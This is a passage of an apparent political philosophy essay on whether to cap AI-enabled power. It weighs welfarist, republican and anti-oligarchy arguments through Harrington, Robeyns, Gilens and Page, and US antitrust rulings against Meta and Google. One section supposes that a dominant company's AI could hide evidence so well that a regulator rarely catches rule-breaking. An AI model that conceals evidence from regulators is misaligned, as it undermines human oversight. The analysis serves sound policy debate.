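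None of these studies tested secure and absolute power, because nobody has ever had it. Herd is right that history is only indirect evidence, but this should make people less confident in his figures as well as in the pessimists'. Suppose that someone gives his theory an 80 per cent chance of being right, in which case Ines has a 95 per cent chance of ruling well. If he is wrong, the chance is only 60 per cent. The overall chance is then

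0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88 per cent,

and K would have to be below 1.5 for her rule to be better than shared power worth 0.7.

Ines could not settle the matter by examining her own conscience. MacAskill warns that people who seek power in order to do good may be too weak-willed to use it well, or may want different things once they have it. They may also misjudge their current motives. He suggests that evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believed they would use power for everyone's benefit and then used it for their own.

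### If the ruler were certain to be kind

A welfarist can value non-domination as a form of insurance. If people can resist or remove their rulers, a bad ruler will do less damage. In exchange, people lose whatever extra good an unchecked ruler would have done. That loss can be worth accepting even if the ruler turns out to be kind, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

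But if Ines were certain to rule well, there would be no risk to insure against. With p equal to 1, her rule would be worth more than shared power whatever the value of K. A welfarist who accepted those numbers would have to oppose a cap that kept her from ruling. This goes further than Luck's "optimal freedom", which still treats lost freedom as bad, because on a purely welfarist view losing it may not be bad at all.

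We would have to be certain that Ines meant well, judged well and would stay that way, and that the machine would keep obeying her. If each of these four conditions had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be 81 per cent. That is a good reason not to base policy on a kind ruler, but it doesn't show what would be wrong with her rule if she existed.

Some welfarists would answer that running our own lives together is part of what makes them go well. Ines could give people much of this by letting them hold elections and make their own laws, and by never interfering. But she couldn't give them independence from her while she kept her power, and that is the only thing she couldn't give. A welfarist who counts that independence as part of a good life, even when it changes nothing that anyone does or feels, is treating non-domination as part of welfare.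 For shared power to be better than a ruler who was certain to be kind, non-domination would have to be worth more than 0.3 on the scale used above, which is over 40 per cent of the value of everything else that shared power offers.

Republicans don't have to say exactly how much welfare independence is worth, but they do have to weigh one against the other. If independence always comes first, people should refuse to live under Ines even if she would end disease and war and nobody else could. Cotton-Barratt is more moderate. He thinks it may be bad for everyone to live at the mercy of one organisation, even a benevolent one, for the same reason that it is bad to be a kind master's slave. But he allows that a single dominant project might still be the best option available.

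People would also have to decide on a cap before they knew who would otherwise come to power, because afterwards the ruler could refuse to be bound by it. A welfarist therefore has to judge the cap by considering everyone who might end up in Ines's place, including the sadists. Anyone who wanted an exception for a kind ruler would need a reliable way to tell her from others who only pretended to be kind.

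## Limits on land and wealth: the argument against oligarchy

Opponents of oligarchy object to rule by a few people even when they rule well, whereas a welfarist would accept it if certain that they would rule well. People feared that private wealth would lead to oligarchy long before AI. They cited this danger in arguing for a ceiling on land in the seventeenth century and on personal wealth in the twenty-first.

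### A limit of £2,000 a year

James Harrington's *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) describes a republic, a thinly disguised England, that he thought could last for ever. One of its two fundamental laws is an "agrarian", a law on landholding, which stops anyone from building up an estate in Oceana worth more than £2,000 a year. Harrington calculates that the whole territory makes 5,000 lots of that size, so even if every owner reached the limit, there would still be 5,000 owners. His ceiling is therefore 0.02 per cent of the total, whereas a 10 per cent ceiling on AI-enabled power guarantees only ten holders.

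The law works through inheritance and takes nothing from people who already own more, of whom Harrington thinks there are at most 300. A father with several sons must divide his land among them, and the eldest can get more than £2,000 a year only if equal shares would come to more than that. The young lord who opposes the law in Harrington's story is heir to £10,000 a year and has four younger brothers, so each of the five would get £2,000 a year. But an only son inherits everything, so a great estate could survive in a family with only one son in each generation.

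Harrington held that political power follows property, above all land. People have to eat, and "he who wants bread is his servant that will feed him". Thomas Hobbes had argued that power rests on the sword. Harrington replied that soldiers hold the swords, and an army is "a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed", so whoever owns the pastures will command it. If one man owns about three-quarters of the land, the country will be an absolute monarchy, and if nobles own that much, they will share power with a king. A republic needs land to be spread so widely that no small group outweighs everyone else. Harrington thought a government that doesn't match the ownership of land can survive by force, but not for long.

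Harrington had nothing against rich people as such. An owner at the limit would have two or three thousand acres, and he thought a republic needed its gentry as long as they didn't outweigh the people. He also thought the owners would keep the law in place. Five thousand of them would never agree to abolish it, because that would be agreeing "to rob one another", and they would gain nothing from a king whom they had to support. This argument is much weaker if there are only ten owners, who could more easily agree on how to divide what they took.

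The royalist Matthew Wren objected that the law was unjust to the 300, and that people with votes and weapons could keep lowering the limit until all estates were equal. He also predicted that ambitious men would turn to foreign trade and make the capital dangerously rich. Harrington, in *The prerogative of popular government*, answered that nobody had to give up a farthing, and that a big city would enrich the countryside by buying its food. Nobles could also win land abroad. He wrote that if Oceana conquered five more provinces, it would have more estates of £14,000 a year than it could otherwise have of £4,000. The limit applies separately in each territory, so a man could own seven times the limit without breaking it.

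Wren's point about trade is the most relevant to AI. A ceiling on one source of power encourages people to look for another. Harrington left money uncapped because he thought it was too mobile to support lasting rule, except in trading states with little land, such as Genoa and Holland. Most rich countries now resemble Genoa more than Oceana. A ceiling on computing capacity might fail in the same way if power came to depend more on robots, data or a secret improvement in algorithms.

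### Having too much money

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the term "limitarianism" for the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. In *Having too much*, Robeyns (2017) defends a limit for the world as it is, as a means of protecting political equality and meeting urgent needs. She doesn't claim that being rich is bad in itself.

Her democratic argument is that very rich people can turn money into political influence. They can pay for campaigns, decide which candidates are worth funding, buy newspapers and found think tanks. They can also threaten to invest elsewhere if a government displeases them. Her argument from unmet needs is that, above some level, extra money does almost nothing for its owner's flourishing but could lift other people out of poverty. In *Why Limitarianism* (2022) she adds that this money could also help pay for effective action on climate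 change.

Meeting people's needs and protecting political equality are separate goals, and a society can advance one without the other. If a government took every fortune above the limit and burned the money, political equality might improve, but nobody would be fed. An AI company might spend all its profits on ending poverty while its owners chose the next president. The needs argument gives no reason to object to that, but the democratic argument gives a serious one, because it is the only one of the two that opposes oligarchy.

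The arguments may also support different limits. In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, Robeyns suggests that governments should aim for a society in which nobody has more than about 10 million pounds, dollars or euros, and that people should limit themselves to about one million. The philosopher Robert Huseby objects that political equality depends on how much more the rich have than other people, which a fixed sum doesn't measure. For example, ten million buys little influence in a country of multimillionaires. A cap on AI-enabled power avoids this objection because it limits each actor's share.

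Limitarianism does not lead directly to a cap on AI-enabled power, because it limits what people own, not what organisations can do. A founder could give away a fortune and still run the company, and a pension fund with millions of members of modest means could own the strongest AI in the world. To extend the limit from wealth to AI-enabled power, a limitarian has to show that control of a company can become political power even when nobody gets rich from it.

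### Keeping money out of politics

A government could try to keep fortunes out of politics instead of limiting them. It could fund parties publicly, limit campaign spending, restrict lobbying and enforce competition law. Robeyns replies that such rules would only partly restore political equality, because so much of rich people's influence is informal. No law can stop billionaires from befriending ministers, and a free country can hardly stop them from founding research institutes.

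An experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published in 2016, shows how money can buy influence without a bribe. An activist group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of the group's members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices that these people were donors and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were at least three times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. This is good evidence that donations buy access, though it doesn't show that the meetings changed anyone's vote.

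Robeyns's reply needs evidence that protective rules still leave rich people with enough influence to justify a ceiling on wealth, not that the rules are useless. Whether they do depends on how often rich people get their way.

### Do the rich get their way?

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed changes to national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups. The government adopted about 45 per cent of the changes that four in five affluent people supported, but only about 18 per cent of those that one in five affluent people supported.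 Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and the positions of the interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted.

Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. The two groups disagreed on 185 proposals over two decades, and the affluent got the outcome they wanted on 53 per cent of them. That narrow margin doesn't look like oligarchy.

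Gilens and Page answer that getting what you want isn't the same as having influence. If middle-income people win only when the affluent happen to agree with them, they have democracy by coincidence. This is like the republican point that a slave who may do as he pleases only because his master happens to approve is still unfree. Their answer explains why the 90 per cent agreement isn't evidence of influence, but it is a weaker reply to the 98 wins against 87, because the groups disagreed in those cases. But they often disagreed only slightly, so the cases are little evidence of what happens when the rich and everyone else want very different things.

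The original study's statistical model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so it omits most of what decides policy. The study represented the wealthy by households at the 90th percentile, which earned about $146,000 in 2012, the income of two successful professionals. Ordinary surveys reach almost no billionaires, so this kind of evidence cannot show how often they get the policies they want.

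Studies of other countries make it harder to blame American campaign finance for policy's bias towards the affluent. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that German policy also follows the wishes of better-off people more closely, though private donations matter much less there. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared many countries in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) and found a slight advantage for the rich. Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard reviewed 25 studies containing more than a thousand estimates. Most of the studies found a bias towards the affluent, but its size depended heavily on the statistical model.

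The German result supports Robeyns, because it suggests that limits on donations would leave much of the inequality in place. But German legislators are mostly graduates from comfortable backgrounds, and if they favour the better-off because they share their views, her proposed limit on wealth wouldn't change much either. Taken together, the evidence makes it fairly likely that policy leans towards people with money, but it doesn't show that a few of them rule.

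### Wealth defence, tribunes and capture

Jeffrey Winters makes a narrower claim that fits this mixed evidence better. In *Oligarchy* (2011), he defines oligarchs as people who can use great personal fortunes for "wealth defence", meaning the protection of those fortunes. They needn't hold office or agree on anything else. Medieval lords defended their estates with castles and armed men. The state now protects American oligarchs' property, so they concentrate on protecting their income from taxes, and employ an industry of lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to do it. On this account, oligarchy can coexist with fair elections in which voters decide about abortion and war, even against the wishes of the rich, as long as the rich keep getting their way on tax.

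If Winters is right, a ceiling on fortunes would limit the source of oligarchs' power, but oligarchs would also have more reason to fight it than any other law. Harrington's solution was to let existing owners keep what they had. He also quotes Aristotle's advice that it is better to prevent such wealth from growing than to look for a remedy afterwards. This advice supports capping AI-enabled power before anyone has reached the cap.

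John McCormick would rather exclude the rich from some institutions than limit their wealth. He argues in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) that elections favour people with money and fame, and that tribunes of their own protected ordinary Romans better. He proposes that the United States create a council of 51 citizens, chosen by lottery for one year, with the richest tenth of households ineligible. Each year the council could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. A similar council could supervise AI companies, with their executives and large shareholders excluded. Its members would still need expert advice, though, and if the only good advice came from the companies' own systems, excluding the owners might achieve little.

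Samuel Bagg, in *The Dispersion of Power* (2024), is more sceptical that any procedure can express the will of the people. He values democracy mainly because it makes it harder for any group to capture the state, meaning to use public power for its own benefit at others' expense. He therefore wants to spread power among many organisations and especially to strengthen groups, such as unions, that can oppose the rich. A ceiling on AI-enabled power would be only part of such a programme, because ten companies at the ceiling could each capture a different ministry if the public had no organisations of its own.

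### A ruling class without a master

Harrington treated freedom from a master and freedom from oligarchy as nearly the same thing, though one can exist without the other. He wrote that the greatest Turkish pasha was "a tenant, as well of his head as of his estate", at his lord's will, whereas the poorest landowner in the republic of Lucca answered only to the law. He believed that equal estates produce equal power and that equal power *is* liberty.

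Suppose that 500 families own nearly all the AI industry in a country with excellent courts. Maya, a nurse, has nothing to fear from any one of them. They can't read her messages or seize her house, and they have never met to plan anything. But they all own the same kind of property, so they want the same laws. They fund every candidate with a chance of winning, and their systems produce the forecasts that ministers use. Every government taxes nurses heavily and AI hardly at all, however Maya and people like her vote.

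No family dominates Maya on Pettit's definition. The families also have no common plan and no way of making one, so they aren't what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team. The argument against oligarchy still applies, because the objection is to a class's hold on the state, whether or not any agent could interfere with Maya in particular.

On Pettit's republican account, the state dominates Maya because she lacks an equal share of control over it, and the families matter because they have weakened her control. Reforms that restored her control could therefore satisfy him even if they left the families as rich as before. McCormick thinks Pettit trusts elections and courts too much, because the rich already do well in them. In a volume on limitarianism edited by Robeyns, Elena Icardi gives a republican argument for limiting wealth.

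Domination can also occur without oligarchy. Torvald could be bankrupt and friendless and still be legally allowed to control Nora. A cap justified only as protection against oligarchy would not help her, and neither would a ceiling on fortunes.

### From railways to data centres

An AI-run army would need chips, electricity and data centres instead of bread. If Harrington was right about what feeds armies, these would play the role that land played in 1656. Ethan Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption* (November 2026), compares AI with the American railways. Between 1870 and 1890 the United States spent 2.24 per cent of its output each year building them. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of output a year.

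The railways made a few men enormously rich, who bribed politicians to protect their monopolies. More subtly, they also decided which land would be valuable by choosing where to put tracks and stations. Zuckerman expects AI companies to have a similar hidden influence over people's choices as AI becomes the main way to find information. Students could start Facebook in a dormitory, but training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so he thinks only the best-financed companies can compete.

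The end of his story, however, supports the other side. American democracy recovered partly through the secret ballot, ballot initiatives and investigative journalism, none of which capped anyone's wealth. The recovery took decades, which may be too long if AI helps the people at the top stay there. But it is evidence that rules protecting politics from money can work, even when they are adopted after the damage has occurred.

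Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, puts more weight on the inequality that existed before AI arrived. He asks readers to imagine the same technology appearing in 1950s or 1960s America, when income and wealth were much more equal, and argues that today's inequality will magnify the harm. If so, a limit on wealth might do as much good as a limit on AI. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* warns that the industry's current path will disenfranchise much of the public whether or not the technology works well. The anti-oligarchy argument has an advantage over most other arguments for a cap because it doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence; a company can get favours from a government that merely believes its promises.

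*Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review, defines oligarchs much as Winters does, as people who use extreme wealth to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. It applies this definition to the few men who dominate the largest technology platforms, and adds that they have steered technology to suit their own beliefs. That goes beyond wealth defence, because someone who wants to remake society may be willing to lose money on it. Lawyers who guard the tax system won't notice this use of wealth.

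Critics saw the G7 summit of June 2026 as an illustration of this power. Ganesh Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, describes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sitting on either side of President Trump, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce beside President Macron. Senator Chris Murphy called it a "nightmare scene". The columnist Joel Kotkin goes further in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He thinks technology company owners now hold the real power in the West, and compares them to the barons who confronted King John.

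A seat at lunch is weak evidence of political power, since in the same month the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models and Amodei could not prevent it. Kotkin points out that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy, but Italy can tax and imprison people. He also reports that employees at the big technology companies give almost all their political donations to Democrats, and quotes a former business leader who says that chief executives go along because they "fear their employees". So at least one old check on the owners still works, though AI could remove it by replacing those employees.

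### Governments and machines without fortunes

Harrington eventually applied his law to the state. By the twenty-first year of his imagined republic, the government owns land worth £1 million a year, a tenth of Oceana's total rent, and has enough income to keep buying. People begin to worry that it will buy up the private estates on which the republic depends. The Senate and the people therefore forbid it to buy more land, and so "put the agrarian upon the commonwealth herself".

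The danger in the story is that a state with enough property of its own would no longer need its citizens, even if nobody accuses it of corruption. Kulveit and colleagues have the same fear about states that live on oil or AI. Harrington's version of the argument can therefore justify a ceiling on states, which the versions based on personal wealth can't easily do. A president who commanded an obedient superintelligence but earned an ordinary salary and owned only a house would not be an oligarch on Winters's definition. Bagg's version handles this case better, because a president who uses public power for a faction has captured the state, even without personal wealth.

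A powerful state that its citizens really control isn't an oligarchy, so Harrington's reason for limiting it is a prediction that popular control will fade once the state can fund itself. Someone who expects good institutions to survive that change could reasonably reject the prediction.

An AI system that gave out rewards like a parent, as Barak fears in *All Watched Over*, might have no property, no heirs and no taxes to avoid, and so no wealth to defend. Harrington would still recognise its power, since it would be feeding everyone. The claim that people are entitled to a share in ruling themselves also counts against it. But the prediction that private power will become political does not apply, because the system would be governing from the start. The natural remedy is to give citizens control over what it rewards. If a few shareholders can change its instructions instead, their power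 needs a limit, even if they have never taken any money from it.

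## A dominant AI company that serves its customers well

Suppose a company called Beacon sells the best AI in the world at the lowest price. Hospitals use it to plan treatments, schools use it to teach, and a baker named Omar uses it to keep his accounts, order flour and answer customers. Beacon has never cheated anyone, and it won its position by making a better product. But its contract lets it close any account on a day's notice without giving a reason.

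A welfarist would find little wrong with Beacon's present conduct, though she might worry about what it would do once its rivals had gone. A republican would ask what Beacon could do to Omar now. If banks, suppliers and employers all relied on Beacon, it could shut him out of trade and most jobs by closing his account, and Pettit counts trading and changing jobs among the basic liberties. An opponent of oligarchy would ask how many ministries rely on Beacon's forecasts. Americans have objected to big companies on all three grounds since the nineteenth century, but their courts have settled on a narrow version of the welfare argument.

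### From kings to consumers

In 1890 Senator John Sherman told the Senate that a people who refused to have a king in politics should not accept "a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of the things they needed to live. The comparison suggests a republican complaint, since people are at a king's mercy even when he treats them well. But Sherman also complained that monopolists raised prices, so later readers could cite him for either concern. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed that year, makes it an offence to monopolise trade but sets no limit on a company's size.

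In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that Congress had wanted to end great concentrations of capital partly because of "the helplessness of the individual before them". He also wrote that the law should not punish a successful competitor for winning. Omar could quote the first remark, and Beacon could reply with the second.

In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, argued that courts had been protecting inefficient businesses at their customers' expense. He thought low prices, the survival of small shops and the dispersal of power had no common measure, so judges who tried to balance them would be making political choices that nobody had elected them to make. Bork wanted courts to pursue only "consumer welfare", by which he meant economic efficiency, counting gains to a company's owners as well as to its buyers.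 The Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1979, though courts have mostly looked at price, output and quality.

Consumer welfare covers much less than the welfare argument for a cap does. It concerns how buyers fare in a particular market and leaves out most of what a company's power might do to everyone else. A court would not count the small chance that a dictator will seize Beacon's data centres, though that risk might matter more than everything Omar saves on his accounts.

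Some lawyers began to revive the older aims about ten years ago. People call them neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who feared big business, but they have different reasons for wanting to restrain it. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that low prices can hide a growing danger. Amazon had accepted years of thin profits to grow, and its rivals had come to depend on its marketplace and delivery network. An enforcer who waits for prices to rise may find no rivals left to bring them down. This is largely a welfare argument, but it includes harms further in the future than courts usually consider.

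Tim Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) is closer to the anti-oligarchy argument, because Wu fears that concentrated economic power will corrupt democratic government. K. Sabeel Rahman's *Democracy Against Domination* (2017) comes closest to Pettit, as its title suggests. Rahman later proposed treating essential online services as public utilities, with a duty to serve everyone on fair terms, structural limits on providers, and publicly run alternatives. Such a duty would probably help Omar more than a cut in Beacon's market share.

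Bork's worry about discretion is still reasonable. An official who could dismantle any company for being too powerful would herself hold a good deal of arbitrary power, which should trouble republicans too. A numerical ceiling would be less arbitrary because companies would know the limit in advance, provided that someone could measure their shares.

### What the courts ask

The FTC sued Meta in 2020, claiming that it had kept a monopoly over social networking among friends by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025. His opinion, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), repeats the settled rule that having a monopoly is not in itself an offence. The government must show that a company has monopoly power, which is the ability to profit by charging well above the competitive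 price, and that it got or kept this power by some means other than outcompeting its rivals. Beacon would have committed no offence however large it grew, because it won by being better.

Facebook and Instagram have always been free, so the FTC argued that Meta had in effect raised their price by making them worse. Boasberg found that they had improved. The FTC complained about the number of advertisements, but when Facebook showed none to a small group of users, they spent only 7 per cent more time on it. Instagram users who had Reels, which shows short videos by strangers, spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app than a group from whom Meta withheld it.

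AI was a major reason for the ruling. Recommendation algorithms had become so good at finding videos people liked that, by January 2025, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' content. The apps now closely resembled TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg therefore put all four in the same market, where Meta had no monopoly.

The ruling gives good evidence that Meta's users could switch to other apps, since Meta copied TikTok even though Reels earned it less money at first. It is weaker evidence that Meta's apps served people well. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but Boasberg gave more weight to how they behaved, and people can spend longer on an app and wish they hadn't. The outcome also didn't depend on what Meta could do to any particular user, which is what a republican would most want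 to know.

Google, by contrast, had broken the law. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that it had kept its monopoly in internet search through exclusive deals that made it the default on phones and browsers. Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021 alone. Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025, in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025). The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its browser, Chrome. Mehta refused because a break-up requires clearer proof that illegal conduct explains a company's dominance, and Google was dominant partly because it had the best search engine. He also expected Chrome to be a worse product if it were separated from Google. Instead, he banned exclusive deals, ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and set up a technical committee to help enforce the judgment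 for six years.

Mehta wrote that the arrival of generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had testified that chatbots would soon threaten search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. To stop Google from extending its dominance into AI, Mehta applied the ban on exclusive deals to its Gemini app and let AI companies such as OpenAI qualify for the data. He settled the details that December in a second opinion, also titled *United States v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Competitors must requalify every year, in case one of them takes the data and then stops competing.

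Mehta found the AI market highly competitive, with plentiful capital, new entrants and no model far ahead of the others. Yet OpenAI had estimated that ChatGPT held about 85 per cent of the American market in December 2024, which would have exceeded almost any cap on market share. Competition law instead depends on how a company won its share and whether rivals could take it away. This is sensible, because a leader that must keep improving to stay ahead has less power than its share suggests, but a company's exposure to rivals can change quickly.

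Opponents of break-ups welcomed the decision. *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls it a giant leap towards defeating the neo-Brandeisians. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, also thinks Mehta was right not to break up Google. But Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, argues that the market will stay closed because Google can still pay to be the default for both search and AI. Mehta himself thought most phone and browser makers would probably keep choosing Google.

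On 2 September 2026, a federal judge in Virginia similarly refused to break up Google's advertising technology business and instead ordered changes in its behaviour, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports. American enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, though trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

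The search case is on appeal. The states that sued alongside the Justice Department want to ban payments for default status because Google could otherwise use the profits of its past misconduct to buy future defaults, they argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google responds that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If that principle is right, the Sherman Act can't be used to impose a cap, because a cap would apply even to companies that had competed fairly.

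### Power over what people see and get

Republicans who write about existing AI start from what a company could do to people, whether or not it competes fairly. In *Digital Domination*, Matthew David Hamilton looks at the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in his browser's private mode because ring advertisements might otherwise follow him across devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour because of what a system he can't control might do. Hamilton is more worried about influence over feelings and beliefs. He cites an experiment in which Facebook made some people's feeds more positive or more negative, and their own posts shifted in the same direction.

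Hamilton also describes power over whole countries. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Facebook had to decide whether to allow it. Elon Musk agreed to censor some posts on X before a Turkish election. When an American used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would run for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. The decision may have been sensible, but it meant a company was deciding who or what could stand for office.

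Hamilton sometimes says that the algorithms hold this power and sometimes that executives do. Executives fit Pettit's account better, because an agent must know about its power in order to dominate anyone, and a recommendation algorithm presumably doesn't. The claim about beliefs also has a problem. Hamilton acknowledges research that casts doubt on how far algorithms radicalise people, and replies that the potential to influence them is enough. But the research may cast doubt on that potential too, because a company that tried to change people's politics and failed would lack the power to do it, rather than have the power and not use it. The argument is stronger for powers that nobody doubts, such as hiding a post or closing an account.

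Hamilton doesn't think being able to delete their accounts makes users free. Avoiding Google would mean giving up much of the internet, including what people need for work. Someone who left social media would still live under politicians whom its users had elected. Hamilton wants companies to explain their recommendations and let users override them. He also wants supranational institutions where people can challenge what companies do, because the companies work across borders and change faster than national laws.

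Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, examines AI in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. People need these services to exercise their basic liberties. If an AI system wrongly denies someone treatment, for example, she may be too ill to find a job. The developers and the organisations that deploy the systems hold the power, and often nobody can explain how a system reached its decision.

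Maas traces the problem to gaps in the law, and proposes legislation that gives citizens "participation teeth", meaning legal means to force developers to take their views into account. Maas thinks that inviting citizens to help design the systems wouldn't be enough, because developers could ignore what they said. Better explanations wouldn't be enough either, since a dictator could explain exactly when and why he interferes and still do as he liked. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, adds that developers should deliberately "design for non-domination".

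If the law is the root cause, a company's size matters less than it seems. A small company whose software decided who received benefits in one city could dominate claimants there as thoroughly as Beacon could.

Splitting a company up might even make surveillance worse. In an article for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, the philosopher John Danaher discusses an argument by the political theorists Hoye and Monaghan that surveillance cuts across institutions, so when watching people is cheap, competition between the watchers increases domination. They also think no agent is in charge of the surveillance network. Danaher doubts this, since companies and perhaps some automated systems can count as agents, but he tends to agree with them about competition. If Beacon split into ten companies and each kept a copy of Omar's records, Omar would have to fear ten companies instead of one.

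### When rules on use are enough

*Digital Domination* ends with three ways of reducing domination that Pettit proposed in 1996, none of which requires a cap on a company's size. A society can protect the powerless against the resources of the powerful, regulate how the powerful use those resources, or give the powerless new resources.

The law could make Beacon give Omar notice and reasons before closing his account, and let him appeal to an independent tribunal. It could also make Beacon hand over his records in a form that a rival could use. Beacon would stay as large as before. People already live under similar rules where a single company supplies a town's electricity. Few of them think of the company as their master, because a regulator controls its prices and it can't disconnect a household on a whim.

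This works only while the regulator can make the company obey. Let G be what Beacon would gain by breaking a rule, d the chance that the regulator catches it and proves the case, and F the penalty. Beacon has a financial reason to obey only if

dF > G.

Suppose breaking a rule would earn Beacon $10 billion. If the regulator has an even chance of catching it, a penalty of just over $20 billion is enough to deter the company. If Beacon's AI can hide the evidence so well that the chance falls to 2 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $500 billion. The government might not dare to impose that on a company that runs the country's hospitals.

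The Google case shows how other companies' dependence on a dominant company can limit its penalty. Mehta thought there were sound reasons to ban Google's payments for default status, but he declined, partly because a ban would harm the companies that received them. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. Beacon would have much stronger protection, because the better it served its customers, the more they would lose if the government punished it severely.

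Slow enforcement is another problem. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the appeal is still undecided. The FTC let Meta buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 and lost in 2025, because it had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly at the time of the trial and could not. If TikTok had already restored competition, as the ruling suggests, the delay may have done little lasting harm. But if Beacon's AI were improving itself, rivals might not have time to catch up.

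Mehta quotes a Supreme Court warning that a court is unlikely to be an effective "day-to-day enforcer of a detailed decree". He treats this as a reason for judges to be cautious, but it is also a reason to prefer limits on size in some cases. Detailed rules on use need constant supervision, while a regulator can check a company's size once a year. Breaking up an existing company is still difficult. Chrome relies on Google's systems for security, storage and other functions, and Mehta doubts that a buyer could recreate them. A limit that applied before Beacon grew too large would avoid much of this difficulty, though customers might have to accept a more expensive or less capable product.

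Rules on use are therefore enough when the regulator can understand what a company is doing, punish it without ruining its customers, and act before the harm becomes permanent. A company that outmatches its regulator can prevent all three. Rivals of similar strength could make the rules enforceable again, because the regulator could check Beacon's work with another company's AI, and hospitals could switch suppliers if Beacon had to close. A ceiling would keep such rivals in business, but Omar would still need his right of appeal, because any of them could also close his account.

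The government could also strengthen the regulator instead of limiting the company. It could give the regulator its own computing capacity and models, and pay for a reserve supplier that could take over essential services. This would let Omar keep the best and cheapest AI. But citizens would then need firm control over the regulator too.

Governments can still overrule the leading AI companies, as the American government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. This power makes a ceiling on the companies' size less urgent today, but it also makes one possible, because a regulator too weak to enforce rules on use could not enforce a limit on size either.

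## A movement whose ideals require dominance: are caps neutral?

A ceiling on AI-enabled power would cost a company like Beacon some sales, but it would prevent other people from achieving what they care about most. Members of an imaginary religious movement, the Gathering, sincerely believe that God wants a single authority to order the whole future. They don't want power for themselves and would gladly hand it to someone wiser. Some utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the most happiness, might also want a single authority, because rival powers would waste resources competing with one another. A cap would forbid both projects, while pluralists, who want different communities to live in different ways, could carry on as before.

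The Gathering could complain that the cap isn't neutral. Many liberal philosophers think a state should be neutral between conceptions of the good, meaning people's views about what makes a life worth living. If they are right, a cap that isn't neutral may wrong the Gathering even while it protects everyone else.

### Aims, effects and treatment

Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes several meanings of neutrality. One is neutrality of aim, which a state breaches if it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. John Rawls thought his theory of justice was neutral in its aims but not in its effects.

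A cap is neutral in aim if officials wrote it to stop anyone from ruling everyone, with the Gathering's disappointment as a side effect, but not if they wrote it to keep the Gathering down. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which was the aim, because officials often have several motives and don't reveal them all.

Republicans may be unable to claim strict neutrality of aim. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, argue that anyone who wants to minimise domination has a reason to discourage ways of life that involve dominating others. They don't see this as a problem, since many people who otherwise want a neutral state would also discourage racist and fascist ways of life. A state can discourage such ways of life and still leave citizens a wide choice of how to live.

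Neutrality of effect is much more demanding. On Patten's definition, a state breaches it if a policy makes one conception of the good more or less successful than its rivals, compared with some suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference. Success can mean having more followers or finding it easier to live as one's ideals require. A cap is not neutral in effect because it would make the Gathering's main goal impossible, even if the movement kept all its followers or gained more.

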